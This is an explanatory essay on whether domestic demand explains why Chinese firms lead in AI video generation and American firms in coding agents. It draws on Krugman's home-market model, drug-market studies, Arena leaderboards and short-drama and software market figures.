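# How domestic demand shapes which AI capabilities a country leads in: China and the United States

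## The claim, the terms and where each country stood in late 2026

China and the United States both build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but their strengths differ. Chinese companies have been strongest in video generation, where a model turns text or a still picture into video. American companies have been strongest in coding and in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. One possible explanation is that each country became good at the AI that its own customers pay for. Chinese viewers watch short videos for hours a day, and American firms spend heavily on software.

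The explanation starts with people or organizations inside a country wanting a product. The companies that sell it earn money and collect data, such as which scenes viewers skip or which suggested lines of code a programmer deletes. They invest part of the money in the AI behind the product and train that AI partly on the data. After some years, their models are better than those of countries where fewer customers wanted the product.

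The chain can break at any step. A foreign company may serve the customers and take the money abroad. A seller may spend its profits on advertising. A country may have money but be unable to build a better model because it is short of compute, the chips and machine time that train and run AI models. And a country can lose its lead because rivals read published papers and download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

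Better technology may also increase demand. Cheap video generators let studios release more serials, which could raise viewing. Finding heavy viewing and good video models in the same country is therefore weak evidence that demand led to the models. For that explanation to hold, the demand has to come first and be unusually large compared with other countries, since Americans also watch short video and Chinese firms also buy software.

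### Whose demand

Domestic demand is what households, firms and the state inside a country buy or use. The popular version of the argument compares different buyers using different measures, setting Chinese households' hours of use against American firms' spending. Hours of use don't necessarily produce revenue, since free video brings in money only when an advertiser pays to appear in it or the viewer pays to unlock the next episode.

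Few households want a coding agent for its own sake. A family wants car insurance, the insurer needs software to handle claims, and the programmers who write that software want an agent to speed up the work. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that demand for a final product creates demand for the things used to make it. Demand for video generators is also derived. Viewers watch short dramas, which are serials made for phones in episodes of a minute or two, and the studios buy the generators. In both countries, then, most of the relevant buyers of AI are firms. The countries differ in how much of the final customer's money reaches the AI company after the app, the advertisers, the actors or the insurer have taken their share.

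Government purchases count as domestic demand, so a police force that buys camera software is a customer like any other. The state can also subsidize chip factories or restrict foreign competitors, but these policies don't count as demand because they can build up an industry that has few customers. If China's strength in some field came from subsidies, that would count against the demand explanation, even though the money was Chinese.

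### Four ways to measure a lead

Much of the public evidence on which model is better comes from blind votes. On Arena, a website where people try out AI models, a visitor types a request, sees two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts these votes into one score per model, much as chess players are rated from their games. The general chat table that Arena (2026) published on November 22 drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models.

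Arena's voters choose the answer they prefer, so a fluent wrong answer can beat a clumsy right one. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people who voted in the middle of an ordinary chat leaned towards the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both. Neither the votes nor the corrections account for price, which matters a great deal to a studio or a software firm.

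Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks graded the same way for every model, which removes personal taste from the grading, at least where a task has a checkable answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who built a voting platform for agents that operate a computer, object that such tests are narrow, differ from what users really do, and suffer from contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Combining many benchmarks helps with the narrowness. Epoch AI, a research organization, does this in an index that scores Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.55 and its successor, Opus 4.7, at 156.31. Each score has a margin of uncertainty more than ten points wide, so the index doesn't establish which model is better. A single score per model also doesn't show whether a country does better in one kind of AI than in another, which is the question here.

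Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which votes and benchmarks cannot. But it misses free use and much of the use of open-weight models, and it depends on prices, salesmanship and which markets a company may enter. A more serious problem is that measuring model quality by revenue would assume the claim being tested, that sales at home lead to better models, because a large home market raises revenue whether or not the models improve. Revenue can be used as evidence for the early steps between home demand and better models, but whether the models improved has to be measured another way.

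Records of research output, in papers or patents, go back decades and cover every country. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, traced 42,971 AI patent filings from 1974 to 2018 and assigned each to the country where its inventors lived. They did so because the owner's address shows who holds the rights but may reveal little about where the knowledge arose. Papers and patents leave out whatever companies keep secret, and they appear after a delay. A simple count also gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one.

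### Specialization and how to calculate it

A country can be specialized in a field without leading it. Specialization means doing relatively better in one capability than in others, compared with the rest of the world, and the usual measure is revealed comparative advantage (RCA). For country *c* and topic *k* it is

$$\mathrm{RCA}_{c,k}=\frac{x_{c,k}\,/\,\sum_{k'}x_{c,k'}}{\sum_{c'}x_{c',k}\,/\,\sum_{c',k'}x_{c',k'}}$$

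where *x* is the number of papers, or of whatever else one is counting. The top of the fraction is the topic's share of the country's own output. The bottom is the topic's share of the world's output. A result above 1 means specialization.

Suppose the world publishes 10,000 AI papers, and 2,000 of them, or 20%, are on computer vision. A small country publishes 1,000 papers, 300 of them on vision. Vision makes up 30% of its papers, so its revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in vision is 30/20 = 1.5. A large country publishes 4,000 papers, 600 of them on vision. Vision makes up 15% of its papers, so its RCA is 0.75. The large country has twice as many vision papers, but only the small one is specialized in vision. Similarly, American companies could have better AI models in every field while China was still specialized in the field where it trailed least.

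Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, applied this measure to 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021, which they sorted into 150 topics by their wording. The United States specialized in a wide range of topics, above all language processing and robotics. China specialized mostly in computer vision, including image processing and object recognition, and in classical statistical methods such as clustering, which sorts data into groups.

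China's specialization in vision and America's in language, the root of today's coding models, seem to fit the demand explanation, but the timing fits less well. China already specialized in vision in the 2000s, before the short-video boom of the 2010s, and America's advantage in language appeared only in the 2010s. Object recognition is also a different skill from video generation, since a program that can find a face in a photograph may not be able to draw one.

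Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on customers. They measured how close two topics are by how much the same authors write on both, and found that countries tend to gain new specializations close to the ones they already have. Papers near a country's existing strengths were also more likely to become highly cited. Those at the upper end of the closeness scale were about four times as likely to do so as those near the bottom. If researchers build on what their colleagues know, an early strength can reinforce itself for decades. Demand might still have set the original direction, but the study did not test that, and it leaves research funding and industrial policy to later work. Its data also stop in 2021, before video generators and coding agents became large businesses, so it describes the research base those businesses grew from but provides no direct evidence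 about their models.

### The Arena tables in late November 2026

Arena's tables give the most recent comparison of the models themselves across several kinds of work. The figures below cover November 23 to 29 and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking digest from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Front-end coding means building the part of a website or app that the user sees and clicks.

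| Table | Top model | Best Chinese model | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 ± 10 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), 1488 ± 4 | 22nd |
| Front-end coding | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 ± 15 | Qwen4 Max (Alibaba), 1752 ± 16 | 9th |
| Agents | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 27.44% ± 3 | Qwen4 Max (Alibaba), 7.30% | 18th |

American models were first in all three tables. The best Chinese model's rank varied by task, with Qwen4 Max ninth in front-end coding and eighteenth among agents. IT之家 warns against comparing the tables. Their scores can't be compared because each table has its own entrants and scale, and ranks allow a rough comparison at best.

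Rankings can also mislead within a single table. The figure after each "±" is a margin of error, and IT之家 treats models as tied when the gap between their scores is within that margin. Qwen4 Max's true front-end score could be anywhere from 1736 to 1768. That range overlaps with those of all the models from third place to tenth, so its ninth place means little more than that it is somewhere behind the top two. In chat, the models from third place to twenty-second are within 24 points of one another. Companies also enter several versions of the same model, which pushes other companies' models down the list. Three companies, Google, Meta and Anthropic, filled the first fifteen places in Arena's chat table.

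Even a statistically significant gap between two models may make little difference in use. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If Arena's scores follow the same scale, the 39-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 means that voters would prefer Gemini about 56 times in 100. In front-end coding, the 70-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen4 Max means they would prefer Claude about 60 times in 100. Claude led the runner-up in that table by two points, so voters would prefer each of those two models about equally often.

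For its agent table, Arena (2026) gives each user one randomly chosen model for a whole working session, with no second model to compare, and scores four things: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise more than they complain, how well the model takes correction, and how reliably it runs commands. According to Arena's methodology, the random assignment makes each session part of an experiment, and the resulting "net improvement" is the effect of using that model instead of an average one. The 27.44% figure is therefore the model's distance above the average, not a success rate, and it shrinks when strong new models raise the average.

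In mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max ranked eleventh on Arena's agent table at 7.61%, against 12.19% for the leader. By late November, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model had grown from under 5 percentage points to about 20. The November gap is far outside the margin of error, but it is unclear how much of its growth is real, because Arena redefined two of its signals in between and many models moved as a result.

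A low rank among agents may also reflect a company's training priorities rather than anything about its country, since companies in the same country choose to train for different things. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, ranked second in chat but only eleventh among agents (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

Rankings also change fast. In mid-July, IT之家 reported Kimi K3 first in the front-end table and in the top ten for chat. In early September, it reported a version of Qwen3.8 Max in fourth place for front-end coding. By mid-November the best Chinese front-end model was twelfth, and about a week later Qwen4 Max raised China's best place to ninth. Viewing habits and software budgets did not change that much in those four months, so domestic demand could explain only a difference that persists through many weeks of such changes. There are signs of one. In IT之家's mid-November tables,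 the best Chinese models placed sixth in video, twelfth in front-end coding and twentieth in chat. One would expect that order from a country specialized in video, even though China led in none of the three.

"Coding" may be too broad a label for what American companies do best. Front-end voters judge a finished page or app by how it looks and works, while Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers longer programming jobs that people hand to agents. Qwen4 Max was twenty-first on that index on November 22. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, at a median cost of $33.11 and about an hour per task. Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 1,203 at $0.55, a sixtieth of the price. Ranking by score alone places the model a bank would choose to repair its payment system above the one a shop owner would choose to make a web form.

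## How a large home market can create an exporter

Economists use the term "home-market effect" for cases where a country with unusually large demand for a product becomes a net exporter of it, selling more abroad than it buys there. Heavy demand at home would seem to make a country an importer instead, as when a nation of coffee drinkers with few coffee farms buys its beans abroad. Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues (2019), in *The More We Die, The More We Sell?*, trace the idea of the home-market effect to the Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder, who proposed it in 1961.

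Linder argued that manufactured goods need customers at home before a country can export them. Most trade economists of his day expected a country to export goods that used its abundant resources, so a country with much land would export grain. Linder accepted this for raw materials. A country can mine and export a metal that nobody there uses, since foreign factories plainly need it and one ton is much like the next. He thought manufactured goods were different because entrepreneurs notice the needs around them, often their own, and inventors work on problems they have met. The maker and users of a new product also keep exchanging information during a period of trial and error, which costs more across a border. A typical firm therefore starts at home and looks abroad only after outgrowing the local market.

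Linder considered home demand necessary for such exports but not sufficient. The demand also had to be typical of the country, so a few rich buyers of Cadillacs did not make Saudi Arabia a likely exporter of luxury cars. He expected exceptions where foreign demand is easy to see, or where a product takes little invention or adjustment. He used historical research to show that Japan mostly exported the kinds of manufactures its own people used, although many people believed it was a large exception that had built whole industries purely for foreign customers.

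According to *Putting Per-Capita Income Back into Trade Theory*, Linder also made a persuasive case that income per person affects trade separately from a country's size, but most later trade economists dropped income because the mathematics was easier without it. They assumed that rich and poor people everywhere divide their budgets in the same proportions. That assumption leaves out a plausible reason for demand to differ between China and the United States. A tool that saves an hour of a programmer's time is worth more to a firm that pays its programmers high salaries than to one that pays low salaries.

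### Fixed costs and the cost of selling abroad

Linder explained where a firm is likely to start making a product, but his argument gives less reason for production to stay there once everyone knows about the product. *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (Krugman, 1980) gives a reason based on two assumptions about costs.

One is that every product has a fixed cost, which the firm pays before it sells anything. Labor is the only input in Krugman's model, and making *x* units of a product takes

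$$l=\alpha+\beta x$$

units of labor, where *α* is the fixed cost and *β* the cost of each further unit. The average cost per unit falls as output grows, so a firm does best to make its product in one place and sell it everywhere. Without the fixed cost it could produce a little in each country at no loss, and a large home market would give it no reason to export.

The other assumption is that selling abroad is costly. Krugman models this cost as if part of every shipment melted on the way, so that only a fraction *g* arrives. With *g* = 0.8, a firm has to send five units for a foreign customer to receive four. Since the firm wants a single location and loses part of every foreign shipment, it prefers to be near the larger group of customers.

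To isolate demand, Krugman imagines two countries with equal populations, the same technology and two industries. Some people buy only the first industry's products and the rest buy only the second's. The countries are mirror images, so if 55% of people in one country are customers of the first industry, 45% are in the other. Wages then come out equal, and firms have nothing but the location of customers to choose by. New firms enter until profits fall to zero. In each industry, the number of home producers *n* relative to foreign producers *n\** is then

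$$\frac{n}{n^*}=\frac{\lambda-\sigma}{1-\lambda\sigma}$$

Here *λ* is the number of home customers for the industry's products divided by the number of foreign customers, and *σ* is the amount a customer spends on a typical foreign product divided by the amount they spend on a typical domestic one. If *σ* is 0.5, foreign products sell half as well as comparable domestic ones. If it is 0, they don't sell at all, and if it is 1, they sell equally well.

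The formula follows from the requirement that a firm earn the same in either country. Home customers spread their spending over *n* domestic products and *n\** foreign ones, and each foreign product gets only *σ* times as much as a domestic one. A home firm therefore faces the equivalent of *n* + *σn\** full competitors in its own market. Abroad, the equivalent number is *σn* + *n\**. Firms earn the same in both places only when each market has equally many customers per full competitor, which means

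$$\lambda=\frac{n+\sigma n^*}{\sigma n+n^*}$$

and solving this for *n*/*n\** gives the formula above.

Suppose that 1.2 million customers at home and 1 million abroad each spend $100 a year on video software, and that a firm needs $1 million a year to cover its costs. The two countries together have room for 220 firms. Let *σ* be 0.5, and let the firms start out in proportion to the customers, 120 at home and 100 abroad.

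The home market then has the equivalent of 170 full competitors, and a home firm earns about $706,000 there. The foreign market has the equivalent of 160, and a foreign firm earns $625,000 there. Each firm also sells in the other market, where it earns half as much as a local firm. In total, a home firm earns about $1,018,000 and a foreign firm about $978,000, so home firms make a profit and foreign firms make a loss. Firms open at home and close abroad until there are 140 at home and 80 abroad, when every firm earns $1 million and breaks even. With 20% more demand than the foreign country, the home country ends up with 75% more producers. It now sells about $47 million of software abroad and buys about $27 million, so it is a net exporter.

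If the home market were more than 1/*σ* times as large as the foreign one (here, more than twice as large), no foreign producer could survive. Krugman checks this by imagining a firm starting up in the smaller market. It would charge the same price as its established rivals but sell less, so it could not cover its fixed cost.

### When selling abroad becomes cheap

In Krugman's model, a large home market matters more as borders become easier to cross, up to a point. In the table, the home market stays 20% larger and only *σ* changes.

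| *σ* | Home firms per foreign firm | Home firms out of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 3.13 | 167 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.84 to just under 1 | no foreign firms | 220 |

When products are hard to sell abroad, distance protects firms in the smaller market, and each country makes roughly what it uses. As selling abroad becomes easier, firms in the larger market can serve both countries, and firms in the smaller market lose that protection.

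At *σ* = 1, a firm earns the same in either country, so the location of customers no longer gives it a reason to prefer one. Krugman finds that with free transport and large fixed costs, it is still possible to predict the amount of trade but not which country makes which product. Historical accident or a government could decide that.

The incentive also becomes very weak before it vanishes. In the example above, with firms in proportion to customers, a home firm earns about 4% more than a foreign one when *σ* is 0.5, but less than 0.5% more when *σ* is 0.95. In the model, every firm still locates in the larger market, but only because the countries are otherwise identical. Slightly cheaper electricity or slightly better engineers in the smaller market would outweigh the advantage. This matters for AI because companies can deliver software across a border at almost no cost.

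Fixed costs affect *σ* as well. Krugman derives

$$\sigma=g^{\theta/(1-\theta)}$$

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers substitute one product for another. Once profits are zero, the exponent equals a firm's variable costs divided by its fixed cost. Take *g* = 0.8 again. If variable costs are three times the fixed cost, *σ* is about 0.51, and the home market has to be nearly twice as large as the foreign one to attract the entire industry. If the fixed cost is three times the variable costs, *σ* is about 0.93, and a home market 8% larger is enough. The more an industry spends before its first sale, the smaller the difference in demand that can move it.

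Krugman tries only a few variations of his model and doesn't claim that his results are general. When the countries differ in both size and tastes, each is still a net exporter of the product it demands relatively more of, though the smaller country has lower wages. In another variation, one industry has fixed costs, while the other has neither fixed costs nor transport costs. The larger country then exports the product with fixed costs, even if both countries have identical tastes. A big country could therefore export AI simply because it is big. Showing that the kind of demand matters requires comparing several AI products within each country.

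The model also leaves out quality. A larger market leads to more producers, each making a different product, but output per producer stays the same. The model could explain why a country has many makers of video software, but the quality of their AI models depends on research, so the argument needs evidence that larger markets lead to more research.

### Evidence from medicines

Medicines are a good test of these ideas. A new drug, like a new AI model, costs a lot to develop before anyone can buy it. The need for drugs also depends heavily on people's ages, which drug companies can do little to change.

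That second feature helps with reverse causation, the main difficulty in testing for the home-market effect. If a country both buys and exports many heart drugs, its large home market may have created the exporters. Or the country may have had excellent heart-drug companies from the start, whose low prices and familiar brands led its doctors to prescribe more. Sales at home and abroad would rise together in both cases.

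Costinot and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting home demand instead of measuring it from actual purchases. They used the makeup of a country's population to predict which diseases its inhabitants were most likely to die from, and used those diseases to predict which drugs the country would need. An older population, for example, needs more treatments for the illnesses of old age whether or not any local company makes them.

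Costinot and colleagues then used detailed sales data from the global drug industry to compare predicted home demand with a country's sales abroad and its purchases from abroad. They needed both comparisons because a country with much heart disease might sell more heart drugs abroad and still be a net importer if its purchases rose faster. They found that higher predicted home demand was associated with higher sales abroad, and that this link was stronger than the link with purchases from abroad. Countries tended to be net sellers of the drugs they needed most, as Linder and Krugman had argued.

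This is good evidence that the effect exists in at least one research-heavy industry. But populations age slowly and drug companies have had decades to adjust, whereas the markets for video generators and coding agents are a few years old. The result is also about who sells to whom, and companies in a large home market might sell more abroad because their drugs are better, because there are more of these companies, or because they reached the market first.

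Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, looked directly at new products, and they too used age to avoid reverse causation. They worked out how old the users of each category of drug were, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how each category's market should have changed as the American population aged and its income changed. Over 30 years, as the baby boomers grew up, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. New drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration moved the same way.

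A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics, which are copies of older drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the increase was 4 to 6%. A 1% rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4% in the actual market, so Acemoglu and Linn read their results as consistent with a proportional effect, in which a market twice the size brings twice as many new drugs. They add that the extra drugs may be less useful than the earlier ones.

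Companies that foresee demand can start research before the sales arrive. New active ingredients responded most to the market at the time of approval and to the market five years later. Since 10 to 15 years usually pass between research and approval, companies must have started work 10 to 20 years before the demand arrived. So if research on an AI product began before its market was large, demand could still explain the research, provided the companies had good reason to expect that market.

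Acemoglu and Linn's theory also leaves room for a rival cause. In simplified notation, the rate at which new drugs of type *j* appear is

$$n_j=\delta_j\pi_j-r$$

as long as this is above zero. The profit *π*, which the best drug of that type earns, grows with the size of the market, and *r* is the interest rate. The term *δ* is the productivity of research, or how many discoveries a dollar buys. If *δ* varies greatly from one type of drug to another, companies will work mainly on the problems they can solve, and market size may make little difference. The same is true of AI. Programming suits training well because a computer can check whether code runs, so progress there may be fast wherever anyone attempts it. That advantage is open to every country, though. To explain why one country leads, *δ* has to differ between countries, for instance because one of them has more compute.

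Later work found a much smaller effect of market size. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues measured a market by what patients, insurers and governments would spend on treating a disease over the life of a patent. A market 10% larger brought only about 2.5% more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would bring about 19% more. If AI video followed the same pattern, a country with twice the demand might get only slightly more new products, and another country's advantages could easily cancel that lead.

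A larger market may not affect basic science at all. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied Medicare Part D, the prescription benefit added to the American government's insurance for older people. The benefit enlarged the market for some drugs more than others, but they found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade. Demand for AI might likewise affect finished products but not the underlying science. That would fit with China's specialization in computer vision research, which began before the short-video boom.

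None of these three studies of innovation shows that the new products come from the country with the demand. A Swiss company can develop a drug for aging Americans. The United States made up about 40% of the world drug market when Acemoglu and Linn wrote, so companies everywhere had reason to develop drugs for it. Costinot and colleagues provide the evidence that location matters. The demand explanation for AI requires both that research responds to customers and that the researchers work in the same country as those customers.

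### Demanding buyers and loose definitions

A home market may also help because its buyers are hard to please. The business scholar Michael Porter studied ten leading trading nations and concluded that a country's competitiveness depends on its industry's ability to innovate and upgrade. In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), he describes demanding home buyers as one source of pressure to do so. For example, a film studio that rejects every clip in which an actor's face changes between shots gives the maker of a video generator a specific fault to fix, one that a thousand casual users making birthday greetings may never mention.

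If Porter is right, counting viewers or adding up sales can miss the customers who matter most. But it is hard to say in advance which customers are demanding. Once a country's camera or car industry has succeeded, researchers can always find demanding buyers in its past, and nobody looks as hard for them in countries where the industry failed. Waverman (1995), in *A critical analysis of Porter's framework on the competitive advantage of nations*, called Porter's case studies fascinating but his overall analysis neither theoretical enough nor empirically rigorous.

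By the 1970s, several studies had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation, and people cited them in debates about government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their findings invalid. Most of the studies had defined demand so broadly that it included influences other than demand. The studies also addressed different questions, so their results did not support a single conclusion.

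Economists define demand as the amount that buyers would purchase at each possible price. If better technology makes video generators cheaper and studios buy more of them, demand in this sense hasn't changed, because the studios are responding to the lower price. A looser definition counts any need that an inventor noticed. Every successful product meets some need, so under that definition demand explains every success, and no evidence could disprove that explanation.

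Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that some studies selected their cases by outcome, some left out basic research, and some examined how an invention spread when the question was where it came from. Demand may well determine which inventions sell but not which ones people make. They accepted that demand was necessary for innovation, but objected to treating it as sufficient and ignoring the supply of knowledge and technology.

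A sound test of the AI case therefore has to measure demand separately from the success it is supposed to explain, preferably before that success. For example, it could use hours of video viewing in a year before usable video generators existed, rather than current sales of generators, which depend on how good they are. The test also has to include products for which demand was large but no lead followed, and consider supply, including compute and skilled researchers, alongside demand.

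### How well the assumptions fit AI

Training a model is a fixed cost in Krugman's sense. A company pays for chips, staff and failed experiments before it has a model to sell, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. But running the model also costs money, and the strongest coding agents are expensive to run. In Krugman's terms, high running costs lower *σ* and weaken an industry's tendency to concentrate in one country.

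Krugman's model also assumes that each product has its own fixed cost, whereas an AI company can train one general model and adapt it to chat, programming and office work. Income from any of these uses helps pay for the model they all share, so a country's demand for one use need not make its models especially good at it. The home-market effect can produce a specialty only through costs specific to one capability, such as collecting examples of professional editing or building practice tasks for coding agents.

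Delivering AI abroad is nearly free, so the main obstacles to exporting it are language, law, trust and distribution, which affect products differently. A short drama written for Chinese viewers needs translation and may contain jokes that foreigners don't understand, but the Python programming language is the same in China and the United States. Trust is a bigger obstacle for coding agents than for image generators, because a bank may refuse to let a foreign supplier's agent read the code of its payment system, while a studio risks less by using a foreign model to generate a picture. A newcomer without a cloud business or a popular app also has to reach customers through companies that may sell a competing product.

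If a government bans a foreign model, or a company refuses to serve a country, that market is closed and *σ* between the two countries is 0. Each country's industry is then roughly proportional to its own demand, as in the first row of the table, and neither exports to the other. Home customers can still pay the fixed cost of a model that the company later sells elsewhere, so Chinese AI firms' sales in third countries are more informative about this effect than their sales in the United States.

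Other assumptions in Krugman's model fit AI less well. His firms cover their costs from sales and earn no profit, while an AI company can spend investors' money for years before its revenue covers its costs. Investors care about sales anywhere in the world, so a company with a small home market can raise money based on expected sales abroad. Krugman's two countries also have the same technology and a single kind of input, but Chinese and American companies differ in the chips they can get. He also assumes that each product belongs to one firm, whereas any company can build on an open-weight AI model.

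Krugman leaves out the information that customers provide, which was central to Linder's argument. Studios, programmers and state buyers such as police forces can supply a developer with data as well as money. How much this favors domestic companies is less clear than it was in 1961. Where the law allows, an app can record a foreign user's clicks as easily as a domestic user's. A local company keeps an advantage where the useful information is harder to record, for example when an engineer has to sit with a film editor to learn why she rejected a clip.

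### Predictions

If domestic demand explains national strengths in AI, the following should hold for video generators, coding agents and other products.

1. The unusual demand came before the lead. Chinese households should have watched far more short video than households elsewhere, and American firms should have spent far more on software, before the models of either country stood out.

2. The customers' money or data reached the developers. Companies should have paid for work on the capability out of home sales or in clear expectation of them, or improved it with data from home users. A lead that came from investors with an eye on the world market, or from research unconnected to any product, would count against the explanation.

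3. Within each country, companies close to the relevant customers do better than companies without them. If a Chinese laboratory with no video business makes video models as good as those of the video platforms, a shared pool of researchers is the more likely cause.

4. The country is a net exporter where foreigners have a free choice. A company that dominates a closed home market and wins few customers in third countries has protection, which is no evidence of a home-market effect.

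5. The pattern extends beyond video and code. Countries should also be relatively strong in AI for games, drones, cars and robots where their households, firms or state buy unusually much of them. Large demand with no corresponding strength is as important to record as a match.

6. Specialization is greatest where selling abroad is cheap but not free. Where language, law or trust keeps foreign products out, each country should have its own industry, roughly in proportion to its demand.

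7. Capabilities change when demand changes for some outside reason, such as a new rule that makes firms buy more software. If they change instead when the supply of chips does, while customers go on buying as before, computing power is the better explanation.

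## What people and firms buy in China and the United States

The demand explanation holds only if Chinese viewers want unusually large amounts of short video and American firms want unusually large amounts of software. Short dramas did earn far more in China in 2025 (more than $14 billion) than in all other countries combined ($3.6 billion), according to 中国新闻周刊's *国内超一半算力在造爽剧？* (2026), which took the figures from a report co-written by a research center of China's broadcasting regulator. 中文在线's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), a listed Chinese publisher's record of its meetings with investors, gives a lower estimate for China of nearly 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. The two estimates probably count different income. For example, one may include advertising around free dramas and the other only what viewers pay.

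The same company told investors that nearly 70% of Chinese internet users watch short dramas, compared with 5% abroad. 降噪NoNoise (2026) reported in *中美AI，输赢难道取决于短剧？* that average daily use of Hongguo, a Chinese short-drama app, had overtaken that of WeChat and of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance owns both Hongguo and Douyin.

The United States, however, spends more than China on software. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put the American software market at $237 billion and the Chinese one at roughly a quarter of that, or about $59 billion. That is about $700 a year per person in the United States and $42 in China.

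AI use differs less between the two countries than spending does. *Why is China's Video AI Industry So Good?* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) reports that China has 515 million users of generative AI, nearly half of its internet users, and that more than half of Chinese firms have adopted AI in some form. For comparison, AI Proem's *AI Strategy Convergence* cites a Stanford survey in which 78% of organizations worldwide used AI in 2024. The table also includes view counts from AppSo's *AI 短剧，未必是"算力泔水"* (2026).

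| Measure | China | United States or other countries | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-drama revenue | over $14 billion | $3.6 billion, all other countries | 2025 | 中国新闻周刊 |
| Internet users who watch short dramas | nearly 70% | 5%, outside China | 2026 | 中文在线 |
| Short-drama views | over 105 billion on Douyin, from its 1,055 most-watched AI dramas | over 6.5 billion on YouTube | first half of 2026 | AppSo |
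| Software market | about $59 billion | $237 billion, United States | published 2026 | Ngai and Leung |
| Yearly pay of an AI engineer | about $57,000 | far higher, United States | published 2026 | Ngai and Leung |
| Firms using AI | over half | 78% of organizations worldwide | 2026 and 2024 | Tech Buzz China; AI Proem |

Several rows compare unlike things. Douyin and YouTube may not count views in the same way, and one person watching a 60-episode serial can add 60 views. A firm counts as using AI whether it has rebuilt its accounts department around an agent or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. The row on firms also compares China with the world rather than with the United States, and the two figures are about two years apart.

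China's software market is about four times the size of its short-drama market, which the popular contrast between Chinese viewers and American firms leaves out. But in Krugman's model of the home-market effect, a country's specialty depends on relative demand. Short dramas earn about 24 cents in China for every dollar of software sales. In the United States they would earn 1.5 cents even if Americans accounted for all short-drama revenue outside China. The data are poor, but even with the lower estimate of the Chinese drama market, the Chinese figure is 12 cents, about eight times the American one.

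Revenue in 2025 is also a better measure of demand than the number of dramas that studios release now, because AI has caused most of the recent increase in releases. 界面新闻's *国内一半AI算力被指在造爽剧，用于研发仅15%* reported that Chinese platforms released 430,000 short dramas in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times as many as in all of 2025. Demand did not grow as much, and most of the new dramas drew few viewers. Of the 221,900 AI dramas that appeared on Douyin in the first half of 2026, fewer than one in 200 reached 100 million views.

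Even the share of these dramas that studios made with AI is uncertain. An industry association counted 270,000 AI dramas among the 367,000 released in the first half of the year, or 74%. *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* (Qian, 2026) reports that the broadcasting regulator put the share for the first eight months at more than 90% of roughly 430,000. The two figures can't both be right if they use the same definition, because July and August would then have added about 117,000 AI dramas but only 63,000 dramas in total. The regulator may count filmed dramas with some AI scenes as AI productions.

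Households rarely buy video generation. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 227 million monthly users at the end of 2025, while Jimeng, the most popular Chinese app for making AI videos, had 10 to 16 million, depending on the estimate. Advertisers are a larger group of buyers. At Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, spending on AI-made short-video advertisements rose by more than 70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

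### Wages and the value of business AI

An AI tool that only saves labor is worth at most the labor it saves. If a country has *N* office workers who earn an average of *w* a year, and AI can do a share *s* of their work, the most that firms would pay for it in a year is

$$V=N\,w\,s$$

Jun Xu, an investor whom Ngai and Leung quote, argues that the revenue available to AI companies depends on the cost of white-collar labor, so it is much larger in the United States, where salaries are much higher. He thinks China's problem is demand, rather than chips or models. A Chinese AI engineer earns about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, and most office workers in China earn less.

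How much lower pay reduces demand for a tool depends on the tool's price. AI Proem gives the example of a developer who earns $200,000 a year and pays $200 a month for an AI coding tool. The tool pays for itself if it saves 1.2% of the developer's time. For an engineer who earns $57,000, it has to save 4.2%. Any useful coding tool would do that, so at this price lower pay is little reason not to buy one.

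Agents billed by the task can cost much more. On Arena's index of long programming jobs, the leading American model cost a median of $33.11 per task in November 2026. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, an engineer on $57,000 earns about $28.50 an hour and one on $200,000 earns $100. If the agent saves one hour of work, the employer gains about $67 with the higher-paid engineer and loses about $5 with the lower-paid one. Tencent's Hy4, which scored lower but cost $0.55 per task, would be worth using for either engineer if it could do the job. Low pay favors cheap models over the best ones and limits how much developers can charge for improvements. That would push Chinese developers toward low-cost models even if Chinese firms were as eager to use AI as American ones.

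China has many more workers than the United States, which may partly make up for the difference in pay. But firms must also want to save labor, and Ngai and Leung write that large Chinese companies, especially state-owned ones, value headcount and resist automation. A manager whose standing depends on the size of the department may see no value in an agent that could do the work of ten clerks.

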